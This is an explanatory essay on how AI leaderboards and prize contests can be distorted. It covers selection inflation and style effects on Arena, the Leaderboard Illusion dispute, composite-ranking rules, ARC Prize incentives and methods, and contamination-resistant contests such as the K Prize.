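Suppose several variants have the same true score, and each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. On average, the noise adds nothing to the score of a rival who enters one model, but it adds about 1.54*s* to the highest of ten variants' scores, 2.00*s* to the highest of 27 and 2.25*s* to the highest of 50.

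The noise shrinks as votes accumulate. For a model that wins half its votes against opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error of the log-odds of winning is 2/√*n* after *n* votes. One unit of log-odds is worth 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so *s* is about 347/√*n* points. This gives the following average inflation, again ignoring ties:

| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
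|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Votes collected after a variant is chosen reduce the inflation in its score, because their noise did not affect the choice. If the top-scoring of ten variants is inflated by 17 points after 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, its combined score is inflated by about a third as much, or 6 points.

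In practice, the variants differ in quality too. If the standard deviation of their true scores is *d*, the best of ten measured scores will be about 1.54 · √(*d*² + *s*²) above the average, and a fraction *d*² / (*d*² + *s*²) of that lead will be real. With *d* = 20 and *s* = 11, the winner appears to be 35 points better than the average variant. About 27 of these points are real and 8 are luck.

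More votes will remove the 8 points but not the 27, which are real only in the sense that Arena's voters prefer the answers. Those answers may still contain more mistakes than another variant's.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that a few large developers were gaining from this kind of selection. Their data covered January 2024 to April 2025 and included about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. To find private variants, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025, along with the models' replies about their identity.

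*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. The paper found none from academic laboratories. These counts may be slightly off, since models sometimes name the wrong developer when asked who made them. The abstract of the NeurIPS version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second, but doesn't name the company.

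Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

The study's most disputed figure came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues created a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest measured score as they added variants. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should not reduce the gain.

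Arena rightly replied that the result depended on the researchers' arbitrary choice of how widely scores were spread. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Voting noise after 1,000 votes is about 11 points, so most of either gain would have to come from assumed differences between the variants. Arena itself estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

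Singh and colleagues also ran two live experiments. In one, they entered the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is about what chance would produce. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the test showed no difference in performance. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from a chance difference.

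The other experiment used two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the variants. A developer choosing between these two would gain more from picking the variant voters preferred than from luck.

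Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly in a future version of the rules that developers could test several variants. The existing rules were evidently unclear on this point, so some small laboratories may not have known they had the option.

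### Votes as training data

Developers also learn from battles what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. It also objected that the paper had counted only 8.8% of the leaderboard as open, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from whether open-weight models count as open. The paper's 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

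Past requests are useful to developers because visitors send some of them again. Of the requests Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data by training three copies of a small model on sets of examples that were 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena.

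| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Arena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not show what human voters would do. In October 2026 Arena published its own evidence, from image generation. Its researchers trained image generators on 5 million Arena votes combined with scores from written criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image ranking. People who vote for an image presumably like it, so the trained model may well be a better product. But a rival without the votes would find it hard to match that result, which also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the votes rather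 than the written criteria.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the current rules

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Arena differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a model customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

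More votes could not have solved this problem, because they would only have made the experimental model's score more accurate, and Meta had released a different model.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the rules in force in late 2026, directly addresses the Maverick case. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, make that model generally available within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If a developer breaks these rules, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

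The rules only partly meet the requests that Singh and colleagues had made:

| Request in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and allow no withdrawals | Developers get private results and may withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, within the site's capacity; the rules give no number |
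| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | Arena may retire models and sets no shares |
| Give more battles to the models with the least certain scores | Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the mark once the model has enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only for developers testing more than ten variants at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers all developers but sets no specific number of votes. The new votes correct for luck in the score of a variant that was chosen because it scored well. Developers can still pick the variant that voters like best, which Arena considers a benefit of private testing.

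Retiring a model can distort the ranking even when the retirement is public. Singh and colleagues simulated four models in a contest whose requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When they removed one model halfway through, the final order of all four changed, because its old results no longer reflected the current mix of requests. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to battles between models that meet less often. This corrects for uneven numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would have handled requests it never received.

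Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but they can't see the private tests. Arena also sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, an arrangement much like the one at Scale AI that worried Bansal and Maini. Arena's code names and blind votes make it hard to favour a customer in a single battle, but Arena still decides how many variants to accept and how often each appears.

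### Long answers and bullet points

Voters can see at once whether an answer is long and neatly formatted, but checking whether it is correct may take several minutes. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to measure how much appearance mattered. Its *Does style matter?* added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then put on a common scale. Before scaling, a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

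With ln(π<sub>*i*</sub>) written as β<sub>*i*</sub>, the adjusted formula is

Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β<sub>*i*</sub> − β<sub>*j*</sub> + γ · *z*))),

where *z* is the list of style differences and γ their estimated effects. The ranking then uses only β, as if every pair of answers had looked alike.

Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these effects are per standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival's would win about 56% of the votes, the same share as a 43-point lead would give it.

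The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place.

LMSYS warned that these results came from ordinary votes, not from an experiment that varied style at random. A long answer may win because it explains the reasoning, and the adjustment would then take away credit the model deserved. Developers can also still exploit whatever the adjustment doesn't measure, such as flattery. LMSYS said it hoped to run a controlled test, which would give voters the same content in a short and a long version.

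In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects for web search than for other tasks, so it returned to the unadjusted formula for that ranking while it studied why. In May 2026 it found that voters in one type of battle favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected for that too. In July 2026 it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Each correction makes the score a better measure of answer quality if Arena has judged the bias correctly, but it also moves the score further from people's actual votes.

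### Several benchmarks in one ranking

Arena publishes many rankings, and the top model differs between them. In January 2026 LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked models in eight columns and sorted the table by one of them. Gemini 3 Pro was first in that column. The standard version of Claude Opus 4.5 was fifth in it but first in three of the other seven.

A *composite ranking* combines several tests into one order, so its maintainer has to decide how much each test counts. In this invented example, three models take three tests:

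| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Law | Equal weights | Coding counts for half | Law counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 62 | 74.0 | **78.0** | 71.0 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 74 | **76.0** | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| C | 66 | 72 | 87 | 75.0 | 72.8 | **78.0** |

Each model ranks first under one set of weights, even though the test scores stay the same. No set is correct for everybody, because a software company should care about the coding-heavy column and a law firm about the law-heavy one. A maintainer who publishes only the equal-weight average hides from both how the ranking changes with the weights.

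The maintainer also chooses how to combine results from different tests. Averaging the scores lets a large gain on one test make up for weakness on others. The *mean win rate* is the share of rivals a model beats on each test, averaged across all the tests. Once a model beats every rival on a test, scoring higher on that test doesn't raise its mean win rate.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules by how many tests in a collection a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. It used MMLU, with 57 subjects and results for 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models. The table shows the median number of tests across all models.

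| Rule for combining the tests | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the tests | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Gordienko and colleagues assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise the score less and can harm the model's other abilities, so a developer might need more tests than the table suggests.

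The medians also describe a typical model, while a model near the top needs far fewer tasks to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, 44 models (about 1%) could get there with five tasks or fewer under the average score, compared with about 22 under mean win rate. Mean win rate therefore makes manipulation harder for these models too, but doesn't rule it out.

A weakness of mean win rate is that a model's result depends on which other models are on the list. In the invented example, B has the highest mean win rate at 67%, ahead of C at 50% and A at 33%. Suppose the maintainer adds two models that score 80 and 82 in law but about 60 in coding and mathematics. C still beats every other model in law, but B now loses to three. C's mean win rate rises to 75% and B's stays at 67%, so C takes first place even though neither model's scores have changed.

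HELM's maintainers first ranked models by mean win rate because their tests used different scales, which makes an average score hard to interpret. For a new HELM leaderboard in 2025, they switched to the average score, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were listed. In the comparison by Gordienko and colleagues, the average score was the easiest ranking rule to manipulate on MMLU and nearly the easiest on BIG-Bench Hard.

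## Prize competitions and the rules that shape entries

Because only entrants who follow the rules can win the money, the organiser of a prize competition can demand things that a leaderboard rarely gets, such as source code, and can influence what kind of system people build. ARC Prize 2026 offers $2 million in three tracks: $850,000 for ARC-AGI-3, $700,000 for ARC-AGI-2 and $450,000 for papers. The contest opened on March 25, 2026, and entries are due by November 2. ARC Prize plans to announce the results on December 4.

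### Offline runs on limited hardware

Entrants submit a program instead of a list of answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 track, they write an agent, test it locally on the public games and upload it to Kaggle as a notebook, a file of runnable code. ARC Prize says that Kaggle runs each notebook twice. The first run only checks that the code works. For the second, the entrant uses one of the day's submissions, and the agent plays the hidden games for a score.

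The machine that runs each entry has no internet connection during the test, so the program can't send the hidden games anywhere, and ARC Prize doesn't need a provider to promise to delete them. The program also can't call GPT or Claude, so entrants have to download a model or train one themselves.

Limits on computing narrow the choice further. In 2025 Chollet and colleagues allowed each run about $50 worth of computing, twice the 2024 amount. The winning team, NVARC, two researchers from the chip maker NVIDIA, found that long chains of reasoning and tool use would not fit into the time allowed. According to NVIDIA, they instead did the slow reasoning before the contest run, using large models to produce practice puzzles and then training a small model on them. During the run, the 4-billion-parameter model only had to recognise patterns and adapt them quickly.

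The limit applies only to the test run. A team can spend as much as it likes on training beforehand, so the rule favours teams that already have a lot of hardware. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 a task to run, but that figure leaves out the cost of making the practice puzzles and training on them.

For ARC-AGI-3, Kaggle offers a more powerful graphics card, but it still can't run a large model at every step. ARC Prize supplies a template built on GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, and warns that it runs slowly on the contest hardware. The teams that came second and third at the June milestone both started from this template and replaced the model with Gemma-4-31B, about a quarter of the size.

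### What the money pays for

A *threshold prize* pays only for reaching a set score. The largest in 2026 is $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. An agent with an independent 95% chance of full marks on each of the 55 private games would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. With a 99% chance on each game, that would rise to about 58%. A team that improves from 20% to 40% gets nothing from this prize, and because only the first to reach 100% gets paid, teams close to it have a good reason to keep their methods secret.

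Guaranteed places are prizes for the best entries, whatever their scores. ARC-AGI-3 has five, worth $75,000 in all, so a team can expect some reward even if it can't reach the threshold. The ARC-AGI-2 track has eight, but its prizes changed during the year. The table's first column comes from the March version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, and the second from the version ARC Prize showed in June.

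| ARC-AGI-2 prize | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Second place | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Lower places | $25,000 for three | $150,000 for six |
| Best write-up | None | $275,000 |
| First to reach 85% on the private set | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In March, ARC Prize said 2026 would be the last year an official Kaggle contest used ARC-AGI-2, and it planned to give most of the money to the top scorer. Under that plan, a team in second place could gain $375,000 by overtaking the leader, so it had a strong reason to spend the last weeks tuning to the leaderboard. Under the June rules, overtaking the leader would gain it $25,000. The largest prize now depends on judges, who mark each written explanation from 0 to 5 on six criteria. This weakens the incentive to tune but gives the judges' opinions much more influence over who gets paid.

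When prizes are guaranteed by place, large sums can still depend on tiny differences in score. In 2025, the fourth-place team scored 6.67% and the fifth-place team 6.53%, a difference smaller than one task in 120. Both teams received $5,000. Under the June 2026 rules, fourth place would receive $10,000 more than fifth.

Two *milestone prizes* pay the leading teams in the ARC-AGI-3 track before the contest ends. Each offers $37,500 to the top three entries whose teams publish their code by the deadline, which is June 30 for the first prize and September 30 for the second. The leading team has to decide whether its $25,000 share is worth giving its code to everyone else competing for the final prizes. Publishing the code gives weaker teams a better starting point, and ARC Prize (2026) encourages newcomers to copy a winning entry and improve it, but teams may end up exploring fewer ideas.

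Paper prizes reward an explanation of the method. ARC Prize's Paper Prize sets aside $75,000 for the three best papers and up to $375,000 for papers that score above 4.5 out of 5. Judges give equal weight to accuracy, universality (whether the method would work on other problems), progress towards 85%, theory, completeness and novelty. Each paper needs a working contest entry, but the rules don't require that entry to score highly in the contest.

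The larger fund requires a paper to average above 4.5 out of 5 on six criteria, which means more than 27 points out of 30. Even with full marks on the other five, it needs more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy. The three top prizes have no such minimum, and a paper about a low-scoring system can do well. In 2025 the best paper described a system that scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It won $50,000, twice as much as NVARC won for scoring 24%.

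### Publishing before the result

In 2024 MindsAI had the highest score on ARC-AGI-1, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its method, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Since 2025, teams have had to release their code before they learn their official private score. They must put their own work under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse it without giving credit. Any code they took from others must at least be open source.

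MindsAI published in 2025 and came third, but teams can still avoid publishing. Entrants see their semi-private scores during the contest, so they can roughly predict their final result. A team with a commercially valuable method can drop out before the end, and the public then gets neither its code nor an official score.

The obligation to publish also covers only the official entry. The ARChitects (2025) say that they had built a better model in 2024, which scored 56.5% in a submission that came too late to count. They did not publish it and started the 2025 contest with an advantage over everyone who had only their published version, though NVARC built on that version and beat them.

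### From program search to test-time training

Johan Wind, who competed as icecuber, won the first ARC contest in 2020 by solving about 20% of the private tasks with *program search*. He wrote more than a hundred small operations by hand, such as cropping a grid or filling a shape. His program tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output, then applied that combination to the test grid. The number of combinations grows very fast with length, so the search can't find rules that take many steps. With 140 operations, there are about 2.7 million chains of three and 384 million chains of four.

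Progress was then slow, and the best score stood at 33% when the 2024 contest began. In that year 1,430 teams made 17,789 submissions, by the count of ARC Prize (2024). The ARChitects and other leading teams used *test-time training*, which means training the model again for each puzzle during the test. A common version works like this:

1. Take the puzzle's worked examples, usually about three.
2. Treat one of them as the question and the rest as examples. Doing this for each in turn gives three practice puzzles.
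3. Rotate, mirror and recolour the practice puzzles. There are eight ways to turn or reflect a grid, so this alone makes 24 puzzles out of three, and swapping colours gives millions more.
4. Train a copy of the model briefly on a selection of these puzzles.
5. Use the copy to answer the real question, then discard it and start again with the next puzzle.

The ARChitects used the same rotations and colour changes to choose between possible answers. They multiplied the probabilities the model gave each candidate across several versions of the puzzle. A correct answer should still look plausible when the puzzle is rotated, and multiplying penalises a candidate that doesn't. Suppose candidate A gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 in three versions, while B gets 0.3 in all of them. A has the higher average, but its product is 0.018 against 0.027 for B, so B is chosen.

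In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and scores fell because the puzzles were harder. Chollet and colleagues list NVARC first with 24.03% on the private set, the ARChitects second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. NVARC combined test-time training with a large collection of artificial puzzles. The ARChitects switched to a model that fills in a whole grid and then revises it, instead of writing the cells one after another. No team came near the 85% needed to win the $700,000 grand prize, so the prize rolled over.

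Some of the prize-winning papers took a very different approach. CompressARC, which came third, uses a network with only 76,000 parameters and no training data. It starts from random values for every puzzle and searches for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, assuming that a short description is likely to contain the real rule. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a home graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

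The games of ARC-AGI-3 required new methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* tested agents on three private games in the summer of 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. A year later Tufa Labs won the first milestone with The Duck, which uses a language model instead. The model receives the game as an image and as text, writes Python code to analyse it, takes an action and looks at the result. It drops its oldest messages so that it can keep playing without running out of memory. Reki, in second place, shows recent images to a language model and prompts it for a short plan and the next one to four actions. It also stops clicking on a type of object once clicks on it have had no effect. The third entry, forge, works much like Reki.

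### General methods or puzzle-solving tricks?

ARC Prize wants the contest to speed up research towards artificial general intelligence, so it matters whether the winning methods are useful for problems other than coloured-grid puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues argue that they are. They say the best systems of 2025 shared what they call a *refinement loop*, in which the system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the result to improve it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that the loops they had seen were specific to one kind of task, but they expected general versions to become part of commercial models. ARC Prize (2025) likewise predicted that the published methods would further advance AI reasoning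 in 2026.

The June milestone also gives this view some support. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model's play, and credited its gains to image input and better base models. The forge team built extra machinery to generate and compare several possible moves, but its best run used none of it. Jean-François Puget, a member of NVARC, later worked on AVO, an agent system that NVIDIA (2026) presents as general-purpose. NVIDIA reports that AVO scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5. That result was outside the prize contest, whose offline rule would exclude Claude.

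On the other reading, the contest mostly produces people who are very good at ARC puzzles. NVARC's model learned from artificial puzzles in the ARC style, and completing coloured grids has no practical use. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, describes another specialised model, which has 75 million parameters, was trained on ARC data alone and has a design that preserves the two-dimensional layout of a grid. After a little over four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor, it had solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but it solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. If the method doesn't transfer well to those, it is unlikely to transfer to other work.

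General models may also be more specialised than they look. While testing Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues noticed that it matched numbers to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that its training data contained plenty of ARC material. Every contest that requires winners to publish their puzzles and code adds to this material.

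The evidence suggests that the 2024 and 2025 winning systems were specialised for ARC. Test-time training is a general idea, but much of their score came from knowledge of how ARC grids can be rotated and recoloured, and of which artificial puzzles to practise on. The 2026 entries are more general, mainly because they use downloaded general models. Since that ability came from outside the contest, it is hard to credit the contest with creating it, but the contest did show how much of it can be achieved on modest hardware.

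### A winning system that the sponsor didn't use

The Netflix Prize is the best-known contest whose winning entry was of little direct use to its sponsor. Netflix scored entries by the root-mean-square error of their predicted ratings. Its own system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the test set, and a team had to get below 0.8572 to win the $1 million.

Netflix also paid a yearly progress prize of $50,000. In 2007 the AT&T team won it with an improvement of 8.43%, using a combination of more than a hundred methods. Netflix's engineers found that just two of these methods, combined, gave an improvement of about 7.5%. They rewrote those two to handle billions of ratings and put them into service. Contestants took until the summer of 2009 to gain the remaining 1.57 percentage points needed to reach the target. Two teams finished with the same error of 0.8567, and the prize went to the one that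 had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

Netflix therefore got most of the practical value from the first year, and the threshold kept thousands of people working on improvements it wouldn't use. A contest that paid for accuracy per unit of engineering effort would probably have stopped after that year. The contest also benefited other companies, because the winners had to publish their methods and many companies adopted one of them, matrix factorisation. It describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

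### New mathematics problems for open models

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Half is for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. The rest pays for smaller contests along the way. Mathematicians write new problems for each contest. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it and a model is very unlikely to guess it.

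In the first round in 2024, a team from the non-profit Numina solved 29 of the 50 private problems and won $131,072. The contest gave entrants old graphics cards and nine hours, or just under 11 minutes per problem. Numina used a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote out a solution with Python code, ran the code and corrected its mistakes. Numina generated many solutions to each problem this way and chose the most common answer. In the second round, which had harder problems, a team from NVIDIA solved 34 of 50 and won $262,144.

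These scores have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so they are weak evidence of small differences between teams. They also can't be used to measure progress between rounds, because the problems changed. But the work was easier to reuse than most ARC entries, because worked mathematics problems are useful to anyone who wants a model to do mathematics, whereas coloured grids are useful mainly for ARC. Numina released a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and the NVIDIA team released another with 540,000. Other developers have trained models on both.

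The grand prize has had the same problem as other fixed targets. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their unreleased models had reached gold-medal level. Neither model qualified for the prize because the companies had not shared them. The prize was meant to reward a first in AI, but it now rewards an open version of something closed systems have already done.

### Collecting the test after entries close

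The K Prize deals with contamination by using test items that don't exist until the entries are final. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced it in December 2024, offering $1 million for the first open-source model to score above 90%. Like SWE-bench, it uses reported software problems as test items.

For the first round, entrants submitted their systems by March 12, 2025. The organisers then gathered problems reported on GitHub after that date and ran the entries on them without internet access. Entrants therefore could not have trained or tuned their systems on these problems, and the agents could not look up the fixes during the test.

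Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a prompt engineer from Brazil, won $50,000 in the K Prize by solving 7.5% of the problems. The best systems then scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The gap is not a reliable measure of contamination, because K Prize entrants had to use models that ran offline on limited hardware, while the best Verified scores came from large commercial models. The new problems may also have been harder, and some may have had faulty tests like those OpenAI's engineers later found in Verified. Konwinski told TechCrunch in July 2025 that he didn't know how much of the difference came from contamination.

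An organiser could test fairly easily whether contamination explains the gap between scores on the K Prize and SWE-bench Verified. Running the same K Prize entries on SWE-bench Verified would remove the difference in models and hardware, and engineers could check both sets of problems for faults and difficulty. If a large gap remained, it would be good evidence of contamination.

The method also makes entrants wait months for a result and leaves the organisers little time to check items before using them. It works best where people's ordinary work keeps producing new questions with answers that a program can check, as when programmers report and fix bugs. It is less suited to ARC, because new ARC puzzles have to be written specially.

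### The case for competitions

D. Sculley and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that researchers should take contest results far more seriously. They say generative models are hard to test because the models accept almost any input and can give almost any output, many tasks have no single right answer, and each output can affect what the model sees next. They consider leakage and contamination the hardest problems.

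Contest organisers have fought leakage for years because entrants with money at stake will look for ways to cheat. Sculley and colleagues argue that the defences organisers developed against cheating also protect against accidental contamination. These defences include hidden test items, running entrants' code on the organiser's machine, and a final score that entrants can't use to revise their entries. A contest also tests all entrants on the same items at about the same time, while an ordinary benchmark can compare a model from January with one from December, by which time the benchmark's questions may have spread across the web.

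Sculley and colleagues wrote the paper while working at Kaggle, whose business is running contests, but their argument is still a good one. Most of the problems described in the earlier sections involve a developer who could see the items, chose the harness or kept submitting after seeing scores. A well-run contest prevents the first two and stops late tuning from affecting the final result. It can also attract a lot of work to a neglected problem. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI in 2024.

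A contest is much weaker evidence about the models that most people use, because the strongest of them can't enter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in a test that cost $26,000. The contest's offline rule and computing limits would each have ruled out that test. An organiser can test closed models separately on the same tasks, but has to send the tasks to the models' owners and so gives up some of the rigour that Sculley and colleagues value.

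Excluding commercial models made less difference in 2024 than one might expect. ARC Prize ran a second ranking for systems that could use these models and about a thousand times as much computing, and scores there rose at about the same pace as in the contest. Ideas for solving the puzzles evidently mattered more than computing then. The comparison is weaker evidence about later years, when commercial models had become much better at reasoning.

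Contest entries are also narrow. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes its Kaggle systems as purpose-built, and the winner is the best of more than a thousand attempts at one format. The winning score is good evidence of what a determined team can achieve on that format under the contest's limits, but only weak evidence that the same system would do well on anything else. A contest can therefore be rigorous and still have low construct validity. Sculley and colleagues' defences keep the answers from entrants but don't ensure that the questions measure general intelligence.

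A fixed threshold can go out of date too. ARC Prize set the threshold for its grand prize at 85% in 2024, when that seemed a distant goal, and commercial models have since passed it on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. By November one had reached 97.72%. If a prize is still unclaimed after models outside the contest have passed its threshold, that shows only that nobody has met the target within the contest's rules, and few people will remember this when they hear that the prize is still open.

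An organiser can raise the threshold, but entrants who have spent a year working towards the old one will object. Guaranteeing prizes for the top places avoids this problem. In June, ARC Prize gave a larger share of its prize money to places and write-ups, which is consistent with this approach, although it kept a bonus for reaching 85%.

### Paying people to write the questions

Prize money can also go to the people who write the test. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 for questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper.

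Contributors entered each question into a system that tested it on several leading models, and human reviewers saw it only if the models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this check. The final benchmark has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Few organisations could have hired specialists in so many fields directly.

The rule rewards questions that models get wrong, and the easiest way to write one by accident is to put the wrong answer in the key. Testing drafts against models can therefore turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 5% of the drafts had a wrong key and that models failed all of them. For 13,000 of 70,000 drafts to reach the reviewers, the models must also have failed about 14% of the sound questions. Wrong keys would then make up about 27% of the questions the reviewers received.

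Reviewers should catch such errors, but under their instructions they didn't have to check a full explanation if it would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of them. The exam's maintainers later estimated a rate of about 18% for such subjects. Even 18% is high for an exam on which a developer may advertise a gain of two points.

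Paying for questions that current models get wrong can also produce a test that is easy for newer models. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Its judges awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prizes. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 tasks on a larger model than the contest had used. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered.

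An organiser could reward correctness more directly by withholding part of the prize until independent experts have solved the question and agreed with the answer key, and by paying anyone who later finds a mistake. Independent checking is slow and expensive for questions that only a handful of people can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* added a reward for reporting errors, but only after releasing its questions.

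## Testing the model or the software around it

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play an ARC-AGI-3 game. The harness sends the model each screen, carries out the move it chooses and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. Every reply costs money, and a game can take hundreds of moves, so the harness's design matters more than it would on a single exam question. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games with two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

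### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

Each game has several levels, and the player must finish one to reach the next. For every level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took with the number a person needed. It calls the result *relative human action efficiency*:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1 under the rule at launch. Suppose the human figure is 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, the last two would score 50% and 10%, which ARC Prize considered too generous to systems that try moves blindly until something works. An unfinished level scores zero.

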